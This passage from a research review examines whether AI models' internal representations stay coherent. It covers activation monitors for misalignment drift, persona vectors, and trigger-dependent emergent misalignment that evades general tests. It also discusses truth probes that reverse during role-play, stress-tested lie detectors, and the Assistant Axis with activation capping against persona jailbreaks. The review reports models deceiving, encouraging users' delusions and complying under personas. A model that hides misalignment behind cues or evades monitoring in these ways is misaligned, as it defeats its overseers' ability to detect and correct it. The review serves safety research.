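The monitor also gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behavior crossed the threshold, 16 at the same snapshot, and four afterwards. The researchers had trained it on measured behavior. Its main advantage is that reading activations takes less compute than repeatedly testing a model's answers.

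It also failed on models that were already misaligned when the new training began. Drift is change from a starting point, so it may reveal little about an inner misalignment that arose in earlier training.

### From a direction to a stable trait

Human writing is full of cruel, flattering and dishonest characters, and representing their traits helps a model predict what they will say. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, we should expect to find an evil vector even in a model that never behaves badly, so the existence of a direction for a trait is hardly any evidence that the model has that trait. The early formation of persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B fits this account well.

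Better evidence would show that the model stays at a particular position along the direction across unrelated contexts, even when nobody asks for the trait. Beckmann and Butlin similarly distinguish a role that a model plays superficially from a persona, which they define as a stable, recurring set of dispositions. They argue that the evil character behind emergent misalignment is a persona in this sense. A model trained on bad medical advice and another trained on dangerous extreme sports end up with highly correlated directions, although neither was asked to be evil.

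Evidence suggests that some characters change a model more deeply than others. An Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model complies with them when researchers have induced the character more deeply. Convincing impressions of historical figures leave a model's representations of truth largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changes them more broadly. These differences are a more useful sign of a stable trait than a persona vector alone, because they show what changes besides the character's manner.

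But even emergent misalignment can depend heavily on context. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when certain keywords or contexts were present. Mixing harmless data into the training, or training on harmless data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training. Such a model may behave consistently whenever the cue is present and like an ordinary Assistant otherwise. Persona-vector readings and behavioral tests on neutral prompts could both miss the misalignment because those prompts lack the cue.

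## How internal directions change with conversation and role

When a cue makes an ordinary Assistant misaligned, some of the model's activations must change, but perhaps not all of them. A model that starts making false claims could still represent them as false, so that its activations change less than its behavior, or its representations could change along with its answers. Researchers have studied this mainly with directions for truth and for the Assistant persona, so coherence here means that the facts a model represents and its character stay consistent across contexts.

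### Fitting a factuality direction

The most direct test is in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked mostly with Gemma-3-27B, the model from the task-choice experiments. They collected yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "Yes" correct half the time. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No". They then trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the activations at the answer token. Supplying both answers let them score even answers the model would never give.

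They summarize the results with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, and the sum runs over all questions in a set. A positive margin means that correct answers score higher on the whole. With invented scores for two questions:

| Question | Moment | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
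| Can sound cross a vacuum? | Before a conversation about chakras | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Can sound cross a vacuum? | Afterwards | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Can chakras heal a broken bone? | Before | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Can chakras heal a broken bone? | Afterwards | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The margin for the chakra question becomes negative because the wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one. If the conversation had lowered both original scores by 3, to −1 and −4, the margin would still be 3. So a general shift toward "false" can't produce a negative margin.

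### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples of inverted answers follow. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The gap between the probe's scores for correct and wrong answers shrank after the instruction and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both results held in Qwen3-14B, though with more noise.

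The original direction had therefore tracked something closer to "the right answer to give here", which matches the truth only while the model is answering honestly. To correct this, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and labeled them by what is true, so the new direction had to separate true from false even when the model was about to give the false answer. They used this new direction for the main conversation experiments.

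### What happens over a conversation

The researchers then gave Gemma two conversations that it hadn't written, formatted as if it had. One was a published conversation about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

The margin for general facts held up fairly well, and Gemma still answered 95% of those questions correctly after either conversation. For questions about the conversation's topic, the margin became negative. Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness questions. The consciousness result is less clear than the chakra result because it depends on a disputed answer key, which counts it as factual for the model to deny having subjective experiences.

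The activations along this direction were therefore no steadier than the answers. Used as a lie detector, the probe would have classified the false claims about chakras as true.

Lampinen and colleagues varied the setup in several ways:

- When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live, the representations reversed much as they had with the replayed script.
- In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the representations swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.
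- A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, which Gemma appeared to have written at the user's request, caused very little change. A story about a model with Gemma's name becoming conscious caused somewhat more, but much less than the conversations.
- After the chakra conversation, they added one exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin moved substantially back toward the correct answers but stayed below zero.

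A conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. This test used a separate direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer should be "Yes". Adding this direction pushed Gemma toward "Yes" on chakra questions in an empty context, but toward "No" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation, so a steering vector that passes a test in one long conversation may fail in another.

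### Did the model change its mind?

At least three explanations could account for the reversals: the model's beliefs changed, it represents what its current role would say, or the probe never measured factuality.

We would expect a changed belief to persist when the model switches roles. The scripted argument is evidence against a change in belief, because Gemma's beliefs would have had to change every time the other side spoke. The partial recovery after one exchange of self-criticism also suggests something less stable than a belief.

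A change of belief should also affect what a model does with a claim. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this mainly in Llama-3.3-70B, using 15 historical personas such as Darwin. They collected claims that are false today but that the persona would probably have accepted. They then measured how far training moved these claims on a truth probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert each claim, then told it that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

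| Training | Shift toward "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 example answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable because its shift is for other falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, the example answers produced a convincing Darwin who mostly gave up his false claims when challenged, often while staying in character. Something like a change of belief does seem possible, but it took more than playing a role. Putting the same challenges to Gemma after the chakra conversation would help show whether anything comparable had happened there.

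### Does it represent what its role would say?

Lampinen and colleagues favor an explanation based on role-play, which fits most of their results. On this account, the replayed script has as much effect as a live conversation because both give Gemma the same role. Stories have less effect because Gemma only narrates them. Gemma's representations of general facts, such as that space is silent, stay stable because even a character who claims to be a god has no reason to deny them.

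The role explanation may also account for why opposite-day training failed to prevent the reversals. On opposite day, the character knows the real answer and openly inverts it, whereas in the chakra conversation it asserts its claims sincerely. A direction trained to be unaffected by open inversion could still track what a character sincerely asserts.

When a model is told to lie, its activations still seem to carry a recognizable trace of the truth. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) fitted separate true–false directions in Llama-3.1-8B for when it was told to be honest and when it was told to lie. Once true and false statements had separated, the two directions were roughly parallel, but they diverged in the middle layers and were nearly opposite by the later ones. Llama appears to retrieve the fact first and then convert it into the answer required by the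 prompt. The same rotation occurred when Llama had to swap left and right to answer from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to deception.

To look for a cause, the researchers copied activations from lying runs into honest ones at a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This produced both the rotation and much of the shift toward false answers. They conclude that the rotation and the lying share a cause, but they don't conclude that one causes the other.

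In the chakra conversation, by contrast, the reversal appeared about as soon as factuality could be decoded, roughly a third of the way through Gemma's layers, and the correct answers did not clearly score higher at any earlier layer. This could mean that playing a sincere character works differently inside a model from lying on request. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models, and Yang and colleagues fitted a new direction for each condition while Lampinen and colleagues applied one direction throughout.

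### Did the probe ever measure factuality?

The stable margin for general facts rules out the simplest version of this worry, that the probe stops working in long conversations. The probe could still be measuring what the character holds to be true, because the character's beliefs on those questions match the facts.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed tests in which truth and its usual companions come apart. In one, the model must answer a sum in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so truth conflicts with following instructions. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.3-70B, eight of the nine existing probes they list scored between 0.03 and 0.39. These probes had apparently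 learned to detect compliance. The ninth did well here but ranked answers backwards on another test.

The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions where the system prompt called for the wrong answer, much like the opposite-day correction. They gave Llama personas such as a flat-earther and filled in either a true answer or the persona's own false one. The new probe scored 0.976, and it stayed at 0.900 or above on Gemma-3-27B, whose representations had reversed in the chakra conversation.

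A probe can therefore still read what the default Assistant treats as true while the model plays a character that denies it. This is the best reason to suspect that the chakra reversal is partly an artifact of the probe. However, von Klinski and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts, and a long conversation in which the model repeatedly endorses a claim may affect it more deeply. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would be a good test. If the probe still separated true from false, Gemma would still represent the facts in a way that the original direction missed.

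A direction can depend heavily on the wording of its training prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions to detect whether a model is being evaluated, using ten models with at most 7 billion parameters. Two directions built from different items with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the similarity was only 0.37 when the wording differed. If factuality directions are similarly sensitive, whether one reverses could depend on the prompts used to build it.

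On balance, role-play explains the conversations best and a change of belief explains them worst. The probe may also be flawed, even if the model is playing a role, because a probe that tracks the role isn't measuring truth.

### Drift away from the Assistant

If representations follow the role, it matters how firmly a model keeps to its default role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma-2-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts per role. As with persona vectors, they averaged the activations over the answers that showed the intended role. The axis is then

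v = mean activations as the default Assistant − mean activations across the other roles

Without using the Assistant's answers, the researchers found the main direction along which the roles varied. It closely resembled this axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The default Assistant was at one extreme, near roles such as reviewer and consultant.

To test how conversations move a model along the axis, other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them well away from it. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The position seems to depend more on what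 the user has just asked than on earlier turns, although the latest message also reflects the conversation so far. In one case, a prompt had turned Qwen into a broker of inside information, and a few ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in about half of the runs.

Models may drift more during coding than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured behavior in much longer coding sessions and found drift across 23 frontier models from 10 organizations, mostly in how the models described themselves and in their tone. Some drifted almost immediately, while one hardly changed.

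Distance from the Assistant is moderately related to harm. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues put a model in a role, measured its position, and then sent a harmful request. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. To test whether movement along the axis matters causally, they limited it with a method called activation capping:

h becomes h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

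Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If τ is 5 and the activations lie at 3, the formula adds 2v and brings them up to 5. Activations at 7 don't change. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's average position and capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign the model a character willing to break its rules. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence held up. The researchers chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the figures may be slightly too favorable. In replayed conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions about AI consciousness and led it to suggest that a user who was withdrawing from everyone contact other people. The users were simulated,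 and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

### A stable direction with changing contents

A direction can keep its general meaning while the order of items along it changes. After the chakra conversation, the factuality direction still classified science facts correctly but had true and false reversed for the chakra claims. Similarly, the preference vector in Gemma still influenced choices under the evil persona, even though harmful requests could score above benign ones.

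Position along the Assistant Axis also only partly determines how a model behaves. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. In *Social Priors* (2026), fine-tuning on descriptions of AI users moved Qwen3-32B away from the Assistant end. Capping limited that drift and restored the Assistant's manner, but the models still endorsed what the training had taught them.

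Consistency within one setting therefore doesn't prove consistency across settings. If Gemma were tested only before the chakra conversation or only after it, either test would find a consistent set of represented facts, but the two sets contradict each other about chakras. A misaligned objective whose content depends on the role could likewise be consistent within each role but not across roles.

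Checks on internal directions need to cover the contexts where people will use the model, including other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that capping thresholds set for Qwen3-32B in English don't carry over to other languages. Testing only small models may also give false reassurance. In the Gemma 3 family, the conversations hardly affected the 4-billion-parameter model, reversed some representations in the 12-billion one, and had the largest effect on the 27-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may be worse at following a long context, but the pattern gives no reason to expect representations to be more stable in larger models.

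## Internal readouts compared with the model's own answers and actions

In this section, coherence is the degree to which a model's activations, answers and actions fit one description of what it knows or is trying to do. To find out whether a model has more structure inside than its behavior shows, researchers have to score its activations and its behavior against the same standard, such as the correct answers to a set of questions. If a probe identifies the correct answers more reliably than the model gives them, the activations contain information that is missing from the model's answers.

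A language model converts its activations into output scores (logits), which it uses to produce answers. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier probing work established that the residual stream contains more information than the output. This leaves open how much of that information reaches the output scores, so a fair test has to check those scores too.

### A model that always answers YES

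Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic questions to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model. Each question listed premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time, and its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

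The researchers then trained linear probes on the model's activations. The questions came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers tested each probe on a structure it hadn't seen in training. The probes reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

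The logit margin, which here is the output score for YES minus the score for NO, already had an AUC of 0.887. Computing it needs no training and no access to the activations, so this may not be a clear case of hidden knowledge.

A small example with invented margins shows how a model can rank conclusions well and still answer YES to all of them:

| Conclusion | Margins |
|---|---|
| Valid | 6, 5, 3 |
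| Invalid | 4, 2, 1 |

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so it answers YES to all six conclusions and gets three right. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairings of a valid and an invalid conclusion, which gives an AUC of 0.89. If we move the threshold from 0 to 2.5, the model gets five out of six right, but the AUC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the margins.

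Qwen's margins had the same problem. They were all positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, though it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. A threshold fitted to one wording of the question worked less well on other wordings, with accuracies between 63% and 83%.

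Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to the threshold and raised accuracy to about 81%, but mostly preserved the order of the margins. So a better behavioral test recovered most of what had seemed hidden.

The position of the margins also explained much of the difference in accuracy between prompts. Across 90 prompt variants and five models, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC of the margin changed much less.

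### How much the probe adds

Villuri and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models from the same family:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

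The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could answer freely because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO, not because it reasoned worse.

The probe's advantage shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008, partly because the larger models' margins leave little room for improvement. At 8B, the margin ranks about 2% of pairs wrongly and the probe about 1%, so the probe still removes nearly half of the remaining mistakes. The probe correctly answered 63.4% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, so it corrected about 52 mistakes and made about 30 new ones.

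The comparison also favors the probe, because the probe is trained on labeled examples and the margin isn't. The probe may partly be picking up something other than how the model represents the logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, apparently because many of the altered sentences are less plausible in themselves. The premises mattered much more when the two conclusions used the same words in different roles. For those pairs, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

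### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to distinguish three explanations for a model whose answers are no better than chance:

- Miscalibrated: the margin ranks the answers well, but nearly all of the margins fall on one side of the threshold. Moving the threshold fixes the answers.
- Concealed: a probe ranks the answers well and the margin doesn't. Recovering the answers requires access to the activations.
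- Absent: neither ranks the answers well, so there is nothing for a linear probe to recover.

Information is "concealed" when the direction used to produce the model's answer doesn't capture it. The term doesn't imply that the model is hiding anything on purpose. The 0.6B model shows mostly miscalibration and a smaller amount of concealment.

One result fits none of these descriptions. When the researchers had the 4B model answer "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, the AUC of its margin dropped as low as 0.03. An AUC near zero is as informative as one near 1, because the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. The output scores contained the verdict but with the letters swapped, which changing the threshold can't correct.

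The researchers also needed a task in which the wording of a conclusion doesn't reveal whether it is true. In their maze task, an ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. The false statements use the true endpoints of other ants, so a probe given only the statement scores exactly 0.500. With four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the model had apparently not worked out the position. This is a useful check that the method doesn't detect knowledge on every task.

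On maze problems with two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That gap of 0.118 is larger than any on the logic questions, and the maze task is the one best protected against surface cues. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That holds for their logic questions, but on these short maze problems the margin was less than half as far above chance as the probe.

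Their last control concerns studies that probe a model's activations for whether an answer it wrote is correct. The researchers built a baseline from ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. When two other language models judged correctness, this baseline reached an AUC of 0.947 or higher on the 4B model, compared with at most 0.837 for the probes. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are visibly wrong. The activations may still contain further information, but a probe that predicts correctness less well than the answer's length and format is not evidence that they do.

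### Other gaps between knowledge and answers

A misplaced threshold can't explain every gap. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. Then they counted how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect answer to the same question:

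knowledge = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

They computed this for a linear probe and for three scores based on output probabilities. The best of the three was the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether an answer was correct. The probe beat all three in every model. Its relative advantage over the best of them averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. Moving a threshold would not close this gap, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

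In one example, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. When asked to judge individual answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked the two correct answers, one of which was "Volvo Buses", above all the wrong ones. For about 7% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked the correct answer first.

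This is better evidence of concealed knowledge than a model always answering YES. However, the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions about the same four kinds of fact, while the output scores involved no such training. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers also raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong result in an early step of an arithmetic problem and had the model continue from there. They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Linear probes detected whether the earlier steps contained a planted error, with an AUC above 0.98 in every case. But the same probes couldn't predict whether the error would spoil the final answer (AUC between 0.47 and 0.53).

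These two results conflict less than they seem to, because the probe's score is high on almost every problem with a planted error, whether or not the model recovers, and so can't separate recoveries from failures. The low AUCs are also uncertain, because a problem counted as spoiled only if the model solved it without the planted error, and the models without extended reasoning solved just 23% to 31% of those problems.

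Goel and colleagues compared the probe with six measures of uncertainty in the output, such as the average gap between the two most likely tokens. None reached an AUC of 0.7 at detecting planted errors. But these measure uncertainty about the next token, not whether the model would label an earlier step incorrect. The equivalent of the logit margin would be to ask the model "Is the previous step correct?" and subtract the score for NO from the score for YES. Without that test, the models may have failed to mention the error because they weren't asked about it.

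The probe may also be detecting something simpler than an arithmetic mistake. Most of its accuracy was already present after the first layer of the network, which is very early for the model to have checked a calculation. But probes trained on four types of error detected the remaining type with an AUC above 0.91, so they weren't relying only on features specific to each type.

*Structured but Silent* reports an even larger gap. It used probes to identify which capabilities a query requires. A query could need any combination of outside information, calculation, and a change to something in the world, such as a booking, which gives eight classes. On 920 test queries, probes on four models identified the correct class 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. When the same models were given four examples and asked to label the queries themselves, they chose the correct class only 54% to 69% of the time.

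That study included text-only baselines but no margin between the model's possible labels. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of the query reached 83% to 86%, also much better than the models' own labels. This suggests that much of the gap arose because the classifiers and probes had 1,600 labeled examples to learn from, whereas the models had four examples and a set of definitions, some of them unusual. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as only looking, even if the user obviously wants to book one.

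The fairer comparison is with the best text-only classifier, which the probes beat by 6.5 to 8.8 percentage points. This suggests that the activations contain information the simple classifiers missed. It doesn't show that the models knew the right labels and failed to state them, and other prompts might have closed the gap, a limitation noted in the paper.

### What the same test would require for preferences

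The logit margin is useful even for preferences, which have no correct answer. Suppose a model compares x and y in both orders, and its margin for "A" over "B" is 8 when x comes first and 6 when y comes first. It will answer "A" practically every time, so averaging its answers over the two orders gives a tie. If the margin is a bias toward "A" plus the preference for x when x comes first, and minus that preference when y comes first, then the bias is 7 and the preference is 1. Without the bias, the model would choose x about 73% of the time.

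The "always A" answers that Mazeika and colleagues interpreted as indifference could therefore hide a real preference, just as answering YES to everything hid Qwen's ranking of the conclusions. Researchers could check this from the output scores alone. If a utility probe detected such a preference, it would be detecting information that is missing from the sampled choices but may be present in the output scores.

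To test whether a probe adds anything, researchers would need:

- margins for each pair, averaged over both orders and ideally over several formats, with utilities fitted to these margins instead of to sampled letters
- a probe trained on the same comparisons
- a separate behavior to predict, which neither the probe nor the utilities had been fitted to, such as which painting the model would save from a fire when nobody lists the options

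If the margins predicted the new behavior about as well as the probe, the preference would already be visible in the output. If only the probe predicted it, one could argue that the preference was concealed. If neither did, the model might have no stable preference, or the new situation might bring out a different one.

Even if the probe clearly did better than the model's own choices, that result would show less about preferences than the same result shows about logic questions. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on the model, so an answer key can show that the model is wrong. There is no such answer key for what a model really prefers, so when its choice disagrees with the probe, the choice could be a mistake or the probe could be inaccurate. Researchers would also have to run the test separately for each role, because preferences depend heavily on the role.

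### Measuring consistency without the model's answers

Researchers can also ignore the model's answers and check whether its internal representations agree with each other. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) does this with pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

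Their method builds on contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The researchers make two versions of each statement, one with "Yes" added and one with "No". They train the probe to give each version a score between 0 and 1, so that the two scores add up to about 1 and aren't both close to 0.5. They treat the score for "Yes" as the model's internal belief in the statement.

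With two opposed statements, there are four scores. The contradiction index estimates how far the model accepts both statements or rejects both:

contradiction = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

If a probe's scores for "Yes" are 0.9 for the safe statement and 0.2 for the harmful one, and its scores for "No" are 0.1 and 0.8, the index is (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.26. If the harmful statement's scores were instead 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the index would be 0.74. A probe that scores everything 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

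The researchers tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters and measured how accurately the probe separated harmful from safe statements at each layer. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy reached 62.5% in 52.4% of layers, compared with 19% of layers in smaller models. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of layers in the larger models and in 1.6% of layers in the smaller ones.

Size may not be the cause, because the groups also differ in design and training. The larger models were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, while the smaller ones included much older models, such as GPT-2, and models that don't generate text. Even in the larger models, nearly half of the layers scored below 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

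The measure responds to meaning. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the contradiction index in the larger models changed by 0.322 on average, compared with a difference of 0.073 between two ways of phrasing the opposition. The word "not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so the probe couldn't tell the two apart just by detecting that word.

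But consistency of this kind is weak evidence of which statements a model believes. A model that consistently accepted the harmful statements and rejected the safe ones would also have a low contradiction index, and the researchers count such a pattern as strong separation. Part of the consistency also comes from the method, since the training rewards the probe for giving "Yes" and "No" opposite scores. And because the study doesn't use the models' answers, it can't show that the activations are more consistent than the answers. Testing that would require computing the same index from the models' probabilities of saying "Yes" and "No".

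### Maps and plans inside a maze-walking agent

Researchers can test a model's goal against its actions as well as its answers. Arghal and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with the maze maps they decoded from its activations. Although the model could see each maze in full, it may take a wrong turn because it is pursuing the goal with a wrong map. Its behavior could then look more coherent when compared with the decoded map than with the real maze.

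The probe takes the coordinates of one square and the model's activations from just before the model starts reasoning, and predicts whether that square is a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. On 11 by 11 grids, the nonlinear probe was 75.7% accurate and the linear probe 39.1%. The nonlinear probe usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was less reliable on walls.

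Arghal and colleagues infer from the difference that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The design of the linear probe is a simpler explanation. The probe adds a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates, so the activations change the score for "wall" by the same amount on every square. It therefore can't represent one maze having a wall where another has an open space. The probe would fail even if the model stored each square along its own direction, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about how the model stores the map.

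The 75.7% also needs a baseline. The outer squares, which make up a third of an 11 by 11 grid, appear to be walls in these grids, so a nonlinear probe could label them from the coordinates alone.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the moves the model made. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

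The paper doesn't report a chance baseline. In an open area, two of the four possible moves usually lead toward the goal, so a random move would be optimal about half the time. In a narrow maze, usually only one does, so the rate would be about a quarter, or higher if the model avoids walking into walls. The 57.9% figure is above this range, but not by enough to explain most of the mistakes. In the densest mazes, it was 37.4%. A better baseline would score the same mistakes against maps decoded from other, similar mazes.

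The model's moves also fit the real maze better than the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. The percentage was higher for the real maze at every grid size, though the two were nearly equal on the largest grids (78.7% and 78.5%). It was also higher at every wall density except one.

Conversely, 61% to 87% of the moves that were mistakes on the decoded map were optimal in the real maze, depending on grid size. The model must have used information about the maze that the probe missed, so in this case the internal reading shows less structure than the behavior does.

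To allow for uncertainty in the decoded maps, the researchers also scored moves against several likely positions of the agent and the goal. With up to ten candidates, the model's moves fit the decoded maps better than they fit the real maze, which the researchers interpret as planning under uncertainty about the map. But a move is more likely to be optimal on at least one map when there are more maps. If a random move had a 25% chance of being optimal on each map, and the maps were independent, it would be optimal on at least one of ten maps 94% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the candidate positions are often close together. A fair comparison would give the real maze the same number of nearby alternatives.

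#### Decoded plans

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had finished reasoning, the best decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning. For longer sequences, the decoder did better with activations from before reasoning. It got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing each move at random.

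Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because real paths tend to continue in one direction and rarely turn back. Suppose each move repeats the previous one 60% of the time. Guessing one direction for all five moves would then be right about 3% of the time, without any knowledge of the model. The decoder still does better than 3%, so the activations probably contain some information about later moves, but much less than a comparison with the 0.1% rate for random guessing suggests.

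The output scores again predict the next move better than the decoder does. The researchers note that once the model has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. The output scores at that point therefore predict the move almost perfectly, while the decoder is wrong a third of the time.

#### Changing the map

None of this shows that the model uses the map the probe decodes. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the model on pairs of 7 by 7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and checked whether the move changed.

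Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. These attempts covered three layers and several positions in the text, including the layer and tokens that the map probe reads. Copying every layer at once did change the move. In control pairs that called for the same move, patching left it unchanged in all 144 cases.

The success with all layers is weak evidence for an internal map, because replacing every layer's activations for the maze text is almost the same as showing the model the other maze. The failures with single layers don't prove that the map is unused, since the model may spread the information over many layers. But in Gemma, similar patching often reversed the choice between two tasks, and there is no comparable evidence that changing what the probe reads would change where the maze agent goes.

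## What an inner misalignment would act on

A misaligned objective inside a model can do harm only through what the model writes and does. Researchers could try to detect it early by reading the model's activations, or by testing the model in enough situations to expose it. Both approaches have good arguments for them, though each argument is weaker than it first appears. Coherence here means the consistent pursuit of a goal, including the preferences that guide it.

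### What behavior leaves open

The case for looking inside a model begins with the red-door problem, in which different objectives lead to the same behavior throughout training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt study a related problem mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume that an AI system has an internal model of causes and effects and always picks the action this model rates best. An observer sees the system's decisions and their results in one environment and must predict its decisions in another.

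Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models that the AI might have. Their equations give the following success rates:

| Patients | Internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
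|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Either | 40% | 60% |
| On the second drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| On the second drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

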